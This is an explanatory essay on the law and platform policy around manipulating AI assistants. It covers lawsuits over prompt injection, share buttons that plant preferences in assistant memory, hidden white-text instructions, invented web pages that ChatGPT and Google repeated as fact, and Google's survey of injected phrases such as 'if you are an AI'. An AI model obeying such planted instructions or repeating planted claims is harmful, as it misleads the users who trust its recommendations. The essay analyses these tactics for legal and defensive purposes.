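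Lawsuits over prompt injection have so far concerned other conduct. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to extract trade secrets, and included a CFAA claim. Pathway (2025) replied that the Act does not apply to public websites. The court never ruled on that argument. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the case after Doximity, which it had also sued, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence settled another suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). That left the suit against Doximity, whose engineers OpenEvidence accuses of posing as doctors. Even a ruling in that case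 might have little bearing on share buttons, since the alleged aim was to extract secrets from a model, not to plant a preference in an assistant's memory.

An American court has punished the use of hidden instructions directly, but on different grounds. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided in Connecticut in August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, put white text on a white background in his filings, telling any AI that read them to side with him. The judge, reading on paper, noticed the odd gaps and took away Elliott's right to file electronically. He compared the text to a private word with the judge that the other side could neither see nor answer. That comparison fits the position of the tracker shop's rivals fairly well, but the ruling rested on the duties that people owe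 a court, and a shop owes no such duties to its readers.

### Britain's test of reliable data

British law fits the example more closely. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, and either intending to impair the reliability of data or being reckless about it. Prosecutors need not prove access or a minimum loss. Temporary impairment counts. So does causing someone else to do the act, so the shop would not avoid liability merely because the user clicked the button. The maximum sentence is ten years.

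A false note about what the user trusts arguably makes her stored data less reliable. A 2002 ruling by the High Court in London supports this argument. The court was considering whether Oleg Zezev could be extradited to the United States for breaking into Bloomberg's computer system. It held that making a computer record a message as coming from someone who did not send it impairs the reliability of its data. The planted note likewise presents the shop's opinion as the user's. Unlike the shop, however, Zezev had bypassed the system's security.

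The harder issue is consent. Under the Act, a person acts without authorisation if they are not responsible for the computer and lack the consent of anyone who is. The note is on the provider's server, so on a natural reading the provider's consent counts and the user's does not. The shop would point out that the provider accepts prompts from links and stores what they ask for. Prosecutors could answer with *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails. The High Court accepted that anyone who runs a mail server generally consents to receiving email, but not to email sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a provider that accepts prompts from links does not necessarily consent to prompts that misrepresent its users.

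The prosecution must also prove that the shop knew the act was unauthorised. This may be the weakest part of the case against any small business that installed a plugin advertised as a growth hack. A shop's claim that it did not know becomes less believable over time, especially if it keeps the button after a provider has told it to stop.

It is a separate offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit computer misuse, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A supplier who sincerely regards the buttons as ordinary marketing does not hold that belief, and if the buttons are lawful, the supplier is not assisting an offence.

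A section 3 offence also requires a significant link with the part of the United Kingdom concerned, such as an offender who was there at the time or an affected computer there. If an American shop plants a note on a server in Virginia about a woman in Leeds, prosecutors would have to argue that the act also related to the laptop she was using when she clicked.

### Consumer law and the adware cases

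The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The label "Summarize with AI" doesn't mention that clicking also makes a lasting change to the assistant. Many people would presumably not click if it did, so the omission is probably material. The FTC does not have to prove that the shop meant to deceive anyone, that the note changed a purchase, or that a computer suffered damage.

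The test for unfairness is harder to meet. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small harm to many people can be substantial, but there is little evidence that the buttons change recommendations, as Microsoft's study showed. The shop could also argue that users can avoid the injury by reading the link or checking the assistant's memory. That argument is stronger for an assistant that lists its memory entries clearly than for one that blends them into a summary.

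The nearest precedents are adware cases. In the 2000s Zango and DirectRevenue distributed programs that showed pop-up advertisements, often bundling the programs with free games or screensavers. The FTC alleged that people who chose the free software had not received adequate notice of the adware. Zango agreed to pay $3 million in 2006 and DirectRevenue $1.5 million in 2007. Both also agreed to disclose adware clearly, get express consent before installing it, and provide a workable way to remove it.

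These people had also clicked, many of them on "install", which is a more deliberate act than asking for a summary, and the FTC still did not accept it as consent to the adware. A prompt that appears when someone hovers over a link is much like a disclosure buried in licence terms, because hardly anyone will read it even though anyone can. The FTC also pursued Zango and DirectRevenue over installations by their distributors, so a brand could not count on blaming the marketing agency that built its buttons.

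There are differences in the shop's favour. Adware ran on people's own computers, interrupted their work and was hard to remove, while the note is a line of text that may never affect anything. On the other hand, a pop-up at least looks like an advertisement. A recommendation that follows from a planted note looks like the assistant's own advice. The cases are also settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. And since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 narrowed the FTC's power to recover money, payments like Zango's have become harder to obtain. (The FTC's proposed statement of 2026, on providers that change their own assistants' answers, belongs to a later section.)

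Rules against fake reviews mostly don't cover the button. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A planted note attributes to the user an opinion she never held, but no other shopper reads it as a review. The shop would be more likely to violate the American rule if the page behind the button claimed to offer independent reviews of trackers while the shop secretly controlled it.

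Britain's 2024 Act also prohibits misleading omissions, such as leaving out information an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. This prohibition fits the button much better than the ban on fake reviews does. The regulator would have to connect the missing information to a buying decision, which is easier when a shop recommends itself than when a food blog does.

A competing tracker shop in the United States could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which also covers false advertising. It would have to prove that a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising harmed its sales or reputation. "Trusted source" is probably too vague, because courts generally treat such praise as opinion. The sales copy that Microsoft found in the most aggressive prompts offers a stronger basis for a claim, because it contained statements about product features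 that a court could check. The competitor would still have to show that buyers were misled and that it lost business as a result, and it may never learn which users have the note.

### Whose consent counts

| Law | Whose permission or interest matters | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Mainly the computer's owner; how far a user can give permission is disputed | Federal prosecutors; anyone with sufficient damage or loss |
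| Computer Misuse Act | Whoever is responsible for the computer | Prosecutors |
| FTC Act | Consumers | The FTC |
| Britain's 2024 consumer act | Consumers | Mainly the Competition and Markets Authority |
| Lanham Act | Businesses that lose sales or reputation | Those businesses |

The user and the provider can disagree about what to allow. In Amazon's case, the user had agreed to Perplexity's assistant, but Amazon, which owned the computers, objected. The district court thought Amazon's objection decisive. The appeals court decided the case on access, so it did not have to choose between the user's consent and Amazon's objection. The reverse can happen with a planted note, when the provider's system accepts the prompt but the user has not knowingly agreed to anything. Computer-misuse law then gives the user little help because it developed to protect whoever controls the machine, whereas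 consumer law starts from what the user understood.

Providers could strengthen their legal position by stating in their terms of service that links must not write to a user's memory. But those terms bind people who accept them, and the shop can publish its button without opening an account. Warning the shop directly would help more, both under *Power Ventures* and in Britain, where the warning would be evidence that the shop knew it lacked authorisation.

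None of these laws recognises the model as a party. The CFAA's definition of a person ends with "legal or other entity", but the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were deciding who can commit the offence, and nothing in the opinion suggests that a model could be its victim either. Misleading a model can therefore be unlawful only because of its effect on people, businesses or computer systems.

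British fraud law comes closest to an exception. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications, even if no human is involved, so a lie told to an assistant could qualify. The offence still requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause someone a loss, and only people and companies can be its victims.

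## False web pages that assistants repeat, and Google's spam rules

A false web page can reach anyone whose assistant finds it while searching, whereas a share button affects only the people who click it. The page doesn't need to contain any instructions. In the best-known test, in February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a web page declaring himself the champion of a hot-dog-eating contest he had invented.

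### The hot-dog champion

Lily Ray, who advises companies on search optimization, had told Germain that a single post on a company's own website could change what AI assistants say. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that he tested this on a deliberately silly subject. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and ranked himself first based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. The others on the list were real reporters, who had given permission, and people he had made up. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

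Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the Gemini app and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, copied Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though Gizmodo says it may only have been slower to pick it up. Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop on duty. When his interviewer searched for it during the recording, AI Overviews described two of the imaginary officers.

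Assistants did not always repeat the hot-dog claim in later tests. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs, AI Overviews replied that no prominent ones had a reputation for it. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical podium of famous reporters, then, when asked for real data, attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. Yet The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Both accounts may be right, since answers change with the question's wording and from run to run.

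### Why an obscure question is easy to capture

If someone asks for the best fitness tracker, the assistant's search can draw on thousands of pages. A shop's invented ranking has to outrank established reviews to be retrieved, and the model will then read it alongside several pages that contradict it. Hardly anyone had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo points out, so Germain's page had no competition. It was easy to retrieve and was the only evidence the model had.

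Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a competing article that named her champion of a later contest in Paris, but the assistant she asked still named Germain. Germain says this is because his claim had by then appeared in his original article, several blog posts and his BBC story about the experiment. The BBC story said the claim was false. If he is right, even coverage that debunks a false claim can make an assistant more likely to repeat it instead of a newer one.

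Germain showed that the trick is possible and takes little effort, but two successes by one journalist do not give a success rate. He also had no real products to displace, because nobody else was trying to be known for the same thing. In the commercial examples he found, Google's AI repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey drew on the clinics' own press releases. He also mentions a study in which, in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT answered a request for the best of something by citing a company's own list that ranked the company first. These examples don't show how often a new, wholly invented product could get into an answer about things people buy.

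### A deodorant that nobody makes

Deana Burke, a marketer, tested that in the summer of 2026. She first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for product recommendations about 8,700 times. According to the software vendor Dataiads, the brand Native appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorant. Burke then invented a competitor, Morrowen, for people whose skin reacts to baking soda. *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* describes the preparations: a web address for $11.25, a three-page site that took about an hour, and one post on the newsletter platform Substack. She wrote no fake reviews and left the site alone for 30 days.

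Morrowen first appeared after about three weeks. By the end of the month, ChatGPT with web search named it in all four answers to two narrow questions about irritated skin, and put it first each time. One answer listed it directly above MAGS Skin, a real, clinically tested brand. Morrowen never appeared in answers to 13 general questions, such as which deodorant is best. It also disappeared when Burke turned web search off, which suggests that ChatGPT found the page by searching and had not learned about the brand in training.

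So the deodorant, like the hot dogs, succeeded on questions that few pages answer. The result is suggestive, but the test was small. Four successes in four tries are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%, and that figure assumes the four answers were independent, though Burke had only two questions. Dataiads adds that stored memories and earlier chats can affect the reply, so a test from a single account covers only one configuration.

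Claude and Gemini never named Morrowen. (MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) says that "other LLMs" recommended it too, but the fuller accounts contradict this.) Some of Claude's apparent resistance may come from not searching the web rather than from being better at recognising a fake. Claude Opus 5.5 never searched in Parikh's spot check, and an assistant that doesn't search cannot repeat a month-old web page.

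Other tests give a different order. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, asked assistants 56 questions about an invented brand called Xarumei, many of which took false events for granted, such as a defective product. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, two ChatGPT models got 53 or 54 right, while Perplexity failed about 40% and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. These questions gave the brand's name, whereas Burke's left ChatGPT to find one, so an assistant can do well on one test and badly on the other. The marketing agency Fractl ran a test closer to Burke's. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), some models recommended its fictional company in up to 100% of runs, so Burke's result was probably not just luck. (China has its own version of the story, an invented wristband called the Apollo-9, which a later section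 covers.)

### Fake shops, and whether anyone manipulated the assistant

An invented deodorant with no stock costs the shopper a few minutes. A fake shop can take their money. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about roughly 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy the brand and what its regional websites are. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports how often the answers showed risky sites, meaning shops that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs:

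| Assistant | Answers that showed a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of these cases, but about 6% of all its answers still showed a risky shop with no warning. Results were worst for small brands, and questions about regional websites produced worse results than other questions. Podqi's choice of questions therefore affects the totals, and the rates for everyday shopping could be higher or lower.

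These figures do not show that any of the shops had tried to influence an assistant. A fake shop copies a brand's name and product descriptions to fool human shoppers, which also makes it a good match when an assistant searches for the brand. Landymore also mentions that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending clones of well-known brands' defunct websites. When the real shop has closed, the clone has little competition, much like Germain's page.

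Assistants sometimes repeat false information even though nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In 2024, AI Overviews relied on a terrible source when it told a user whose cheese kept sliding off the pizza to add glue. Germain and Burke, however, said they meant to influence assistants. When nobody admits this, investigators need other evidence of intent, such as text that human visitors can't see or a batch of matching articles that one company paid for.

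A ban can deter people who are trying to manipulate an assistant, but it does nothing about an assistant that picks up jokes and fake shops on its own. A shopper whose card number is stolen suffers the same harm whether or not the thief meant to target ChatGPT. Better checks on sources would help in both cases.

### What Google changed in May 2026

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam that opens its long-standing policy for websites in its search results. Schwartz gives both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition covered techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one replaces the part about ranking with "featuring content prominently", and one of its examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Because this includes attempts,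 a page can break the rule even if it never appears in an AI response.

The existing prohibitions now plainly apply to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The most relevant ones in Google's current policy would affect a shop that sells fitness trackers roughly as follows:

| Rule | What it prohibits | How the tracker shop might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Text meant only for search engines that visitors can't easily see | Praising its tracker in white letters on a white page |
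| Cloaking | Showing search engines and visitors different content in order to mislead | Giving Google's crawler a page of reviews and visitors a sales page |
| Scaled content abuse | Producing many pages of little value, mainly to manipulate rankings | Publishing hundreds of near-identical "best tracker" pages |
| Link spam | Buying links for ranking without marking them as paid | Paying bloggers for articles with unmarked links |
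| Site reputation | Placing outside content on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking | Putting its own ranking on an unrelated medical site |
| Scam and fraud | Impersonating a business, or giving intentionally false information about one | Pretending to be a known brand's official shop |

(Google enforces the site reputation rule differently in the European Economic Area, as the next section explains.)

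Morrowen's website seems to fall under the last rule, since it deliberately gave false information about a business. Germain's article is harder to classify because it was one visible page on his own site and was about hot dogs, not a business or service. Google would have to rely on its general ban on deceiving users, which it can do because the policy allows it to act against any spam practice it detects. A company that honestly thinks its tracker is the best and ranks it first on its own blog is an even harder case, because readers might call the ranking biased, but it isn't obviously deceptive.

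On the same day, Google published a guide for site owners, which says that creating a separate page for every way someone might phrase a question, mainly to manipulate AI answers, counts as scaled content abuse. The guide also advises against seeking "inauthentic mentions" of a product on other people's sites, because this "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The phrase comes from this advice about what works, although PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists inauthentic mentions among the practices that the spam policy prohibits. Paid mentions can still break the link rule if they include unmarked links that pass on ranking credit. A paid mention without a link is much less clearly covered.

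Another gap is that the policy refers to AI responses "in Google Search", which does not naturally include the separate Gemini app, although the app repeated Germain's ranking too. Removing a page from Search might also keep it out of the app's answers, but the policy doesn't guarantee that.

### How Google finds violations and what it can do about them

Google relies mostly on automated systems to detect spam, including one called SpamBrain. Its staff also review some sites by hand and can impose a penalty that Google calls a "manual action". Anyone can report a site, and in April 2026 Google announced that it may use these reports to take manual action. That could help with pages like Germain's, which a person can recognise as nonsense more easily than a system that looks for patterns across many sites can.

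A site that breaks Google's spam rules may rank lower in its search results or disappear from them. If the site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google can also exclude it from features such as Top Stories or remove more of its pages from results. These penalties apply only to Google's own results, so a page that disappears from Google may still turn up in ChatGPT. Google doesn't fine anyone or contact users who have already read the false answer.

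Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the May change as a clarification that the spam policies cover all of Search. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* attributes the change to Germain's hot dog experiment, but Google's entry doesn't mention him. If the old rules already applied to AI answers, Google could have acted long before he published it. In May 2025, a year before the clarification, Ray publicly described companies getting into AI Overviews by ranking themselves first, and called the tactic "remarkably simple". Marketers can no longer use unclear rules as an excuse, though fake pages are still as hard to detect as they were before the clarification.

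PPC Land doubts that enforcement will follow quickly. Google announced its site reputation rule in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. With paid links, Google took a decade to get from its 2012 Penguin update to the full use of SpamBrain. Ray also compares the new guidance to Penguin, which made unnatural links detectable at scale, and PPC Land reads her comparison as a sign that Google is moving towards detecting unnatural mentions too. Another commenter in the same LinkedIn discussion thought that Google's long experience with links could give it a head start. That seems fair for bought mentions, but less so for a single false page, which doesn't leave a pattern across many sites as bought mentions do.

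### Google's search for hidden instructions

Google published a different kind of evidence in April 2026. Its security researchers wanted to know how many public web pages contain prompt injections, so Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. The search had three steps:

1. A program looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Gemini judged what the suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
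3. People checked what was left.

The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless: research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection that quote the phrases attackers use. For example, a security blog explaining how a tracker shop hid a command would match, just as the shop's own page would.

The researchers found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page led agents to text that never finished loading. Other sites had prompts telling assistants to promote their business over others, and one of these prompts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but most of these attempts were crude and looked like experiments.

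Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't say what share of the pages was promotional or malicious. The increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive's size varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this, so part of the increase could come from searching more pages. Google acknowledges that the search could miss unusual wording and left out most social media. Google counted attempts but didn't test whether they worked on any assistant.

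The survey would have missed both Germain's and Burke's pages, because they contained false claims but no commands. Even an excellent filter for hidden instructions can let through a page about an invented contest. Google does not expect a complete fix even for commands. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

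### What the other providers have said

Google and OpenAI both told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. OpenAI has removed fraudulent websites from ChatGPT's search index, according to a company statement in Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*. This protects later users from those sites, but a scammer can open another shop under a new address. Dataiads contrasts this with Google Shopping, where sellers must show that they have a real product, a price and stock. Dataiads has an interest in the comparison because it sells services for preparing such product data, but Morrowen could hardly have met those requirements.

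In February 2026, Microsoft, which runs Bing, joined Google in warning that special versions of pages for AI crawlers count as cloaking, though this was informal guidance, according to PPC Land. Perplexity's BrowseSafe is not designed to check whether a shop or a contest is real. For Anthropic, the evidence here is Claude's good behaviour in Germain's and Burke's tests, not a published rule about sources.

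### Can outsiders see the rules at work?

Google announces some of its enforcement as spam updates, its term for notable improvements to its automated spam detection. It released four in 2026, in March, June, August and September, compared with one in all of 2025, but it says little about what they target. Google described the June update only as "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) notes that when the August update ended, Google had not said whether the update targeted manipulation of AI answers.

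None of these announcements names a site that Google penalized for manipulating AI answers. Google notifies site owners of manual actions privately, so outsiders have to infer penalties from falling visibility. In *Prediction*, an October column in Search Engine Journal, Ray writes that lists in which companies rank themselves first already appear to work less well in AI Overviews. She later charted six sites whose mass-produced pages fell sharply during a general ranking update in November. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026), she saw similar drops in how often AI Overviews and AI Mode cited them. This is the best sign so far that Google's changes affect AI answers, but Ray did not name the sites, and a general ranking update can lower a page without anyone judging it to be spam.

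Citations can also fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Reddit's share of the sources cited by ChatGPT dropped from 3.83% to 0.52% within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Spam Update, Generative UI In AIOs, Reddit Drop* (2026). The first part of the drop coincided with a change in how ChatGPT searches, and the rest remains unexplained. Someone who had just reported a spammer on Reddit might easily have mistaken the drop for a response to their report.

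Repeating the well-known experiments does not answer the question either. Germain's ranking may have disappeared from some answers because Google improved its checks, because someone dealt with that one embarrassing case, or because news coverage gave the assistants better sources. Gemini never named Burke's deodorant when she ran her test after the May clarification, but nobody had tried the same deodorant on Gemini before May. A better test would publish several invented products on obscure subjects and ask the same questions before and after a spam update. It would also need to follow small, honest businesses in equally obscure niches, because a new shop with three pages and no reviews can look much like Morrowen.

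## What European Union law covers, and where it limits platforms

Google can lower a page in its results, but it cannot punish the company that paid for it. European Union law can sometimes punish that company, and it also places duties on providers whose assistants repeat the page's claims.

Suppose a company that makes fitness trackers secretly pays an agency to place a "best trackers" ranking on three review sites. The ranking puts the company's tracker first, citing invented battery tests. A woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT which tracker to buy. It searches the web, finds the ranking and recommends the tracker.

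| Law | Whom it binds | What an authority must prove | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders and anyone acting for them | For blacklisted practices, only the practice itself; otherwise also a likely effect on consumers' decisions | National consumer authorities; competitors and consumer groups where national law lets them sue |
| Directive 2013/40 on cyberattacks | Anyone | Intentional interference with data or systems without permission | Police and prosecutors |
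| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Suppliers and users of an AI system | Manipulative or deceptive techniques, distorted behaviour and significant harm | National authorities; also the Commission's AI Office if one company makes both model and assistant |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Companies that supply the models | Failure to assess risks or protect the model | The European Commission |
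| Digital Services Act, duties on the largest services | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Failure to assess or reduce systemic risks | The Commission, with national regulators |

### Consumer law and the company that paid

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 best fits the tracker company's case. Directives take effect through national laws, so details vary, but every member state must ban the practices on this directive's blacklist. These include using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for it. A French regulator relying on this ban would have to prove the payment and the missing disclosure, but not that the ranking misled anyone, that the company meant any harm, or that ChatGPT ever read the page. In 2021, in a dispute between two German clothing retailers, the EU's Court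 of Justice held that payment can be any benefit of economic value. Free trackers given in return for a good ranking could therefore count as payment.

The invented battery tests break a more general rule against misleading claims, including claims about test results. The regulator must also show that the claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, which should not be hard if the tracker came first because of its claimed battery life. The directive treats anyone acting on a trader's behalf as a trader, so the agency cannot avoid liability by arguing that it only optimized content for a client.

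The blacklist also bans writing or commissioning false consumer reviews. That ban would apply if the sites presented the ranking as the votes of people who had bought the trackers, but probably not if it looked like an editor's work.

Finding the payment is harder than applying the law to it. The regulator can demand business records, but it must first suspect this ranking among thousands, and nothing on the page shows that anyone paid for it.

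The directive also leaves a gap when the review sites label the ranking "sponsored". The company has then disclosed its payment, even if ChatGPT drops the label and the woman in Lyon never sees it. Another blacklisted practice is showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher place in them. But the EU's explanation of that rule refers to payments to the search provider, and OpenAI received nothing from the tracker company. The rule would apply to a provider that sold places in its answers without disclosing it.

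### Interference with data

Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and "without right" alters, damages, deletes or suppresses data on an information system, at least when the case is not minor. The tracker company did none of this, because it put text on websites with their owners' agreement and OpenAI's own software fetched it. If the company had hacked the review sites to insert the ranking, the offence could apply.

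A share button that plants a note in an assistant's memory of a user is a closer case. The offence of interfering with data does not mention adding data, so a shop could argue that it had altered nothing. A separate offence of disrupting a system does cover "inputting" data. On consent, the directive may protect users better than Britain's Computer Misuse Act. It defines "without right" partly as lacking authorisation from the owner or "another right holder" of the system or part of it. A user could plausibly claim to be a right holder in her own account, whereas under the British Act the consent that matters is probably the provider's.

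### Whether the AI Act's ban on manipulation reaches an outsider

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
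- Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5 probably does not cover the tracker company, even if these conditions are met. The company did not supply ChatGPT, and it "used" ChatGPT only loosely, by benefiting from it. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and the company has no authority over ChatGPT. A regulator could argue that Article 5 bans "use" without mentioning deployers, but the deceptive technique would still have to be the system's own, and here the deception was on a web page that ChatGPT relied on.

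OpenAI supplied the system but did not set out to deceive anyone. Under a recital that explains the ban, regulators may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause is outside the provider's control and the provider could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that false rankings were unforeseeable after the BBC's hot-dog experiment, but failing to stop a known trick is not the same as purposefully manipulating users.

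The harm must also be significant, and few people would say that of the woman paying €60 too much for a tracker. The Act also counts harm to a group, so a regulator could try to add up the losses from thousands of purchases. It would have a much stronger case if the product were a wristband that falsely claimed to measure blood sugar and a diabetic relied on it.

The ban fits better when the assistant's operator does the manipulating. The experimental travel site that told its booking assistant to push flights at roughly double the price would count as a deployer, and an overpayment of several hundred dollars is easier to call significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the recital, the ban adds to consumer law rather than replacing it, so it matters less that the tracker company probably falls outside the ban.

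### What the provider must do about manipulated answers

The AI Act has separate rules for the models behind assistants. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can pose systemic risks. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. This last duty mainly covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access. It hardly helps against a false ranking on a third-party website, because the ranking doesn't change the model. It is more relevant to data poisoning, which alters the model itself.

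The duty to assess risks, which a voluntary code of practice guides providers on how to meet, is not much more useful here. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) point out in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* that the code mentions a model's tendency to produce misinformation or obscure its sources, but does not make misinformation a category of systemic risk. They therefore doubt whether providers will assess it. The code does include harmful manipulation, but only in the sense of people using a model to deceive or persuade the public, not people deceiving the model.

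Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a ranking of fitness trackers may not count as a systemic risk, and withdrawing a model over one would be clearly disproportionate.

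The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more promising because it regulates how the largest platforms and search engines operate. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, among which the Act counts consumer protection and media pluralism. Providers must also consider how deliberate manipulation of their service affects the risks, and the tracker company's tactic fits that description. Another listed risk is the spread of illegal content, which the Act defines to include information that breaks consumer law, so the unlabelled ranking would qualify.

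None of this makes OpenAI liable for one bad recommendation. The Commission would have to show that the company's assessment or countermeasures were inadequate. The woman in Lyon could not show that by herself, but a study might if it found that bought rankings routinely appeared in answers.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to get this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit,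 Roblox under Digital Services Act*. After that, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", in cooperation with Ireland's media regulator. How far this power extends beyond search is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would also have to assess its risks.

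Duties that covered only search would probably still apply to the tracker ranking, because ChatGPT found it by searching. They might not apply to a planted memory or a brand preference from training. ChatGPT also does not search every time, so such duties could apply to a question about trackers on one attempt and not on the next.

Google Search and Bing have had the same status since 2023, so the duties already cover AI Overviews and Copilot in Bing. Outsiders can see little of what these duties produce. Çetin and colleagues note that Google's published risk assessment for 2024 discusses generative AI at length but never names AI Overviews or Gemini. Google wrote a separate assessment of AI Overviews for the Commission but did not publish it. Neither the DSA nor Google's spam policy clearly covers the standalone Gemini app.

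Vetted researchers may learn more, because the DSA lets them request internal data for studies of systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether AI Overviews harm news sites. For ChatGPT, such data could show how often it retrieves pages that belong to a paid network. Outsiders have so far had to estimate this by typing in thousands of questions.

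OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT for Europe a few weeks before the designation, and it will also have to publish an archive of them. The archive would presumably not include the tracker company's ranking, because the company paid an agency, not OpenAI.

### When a rule against spam may be unfair to publishers

The DSA pushes large search engines to reduce manipulation. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the most powerful technology companies as "gatekeepers", limits how those companies may do this. A gatekeeper must rank other companies' pages on fair and non-discriminatory conditions and give businesses fair access to its search engine. These requirements conflicted with Google's site reputation policy, which prohibits outside content that exploits a website's good ranking.

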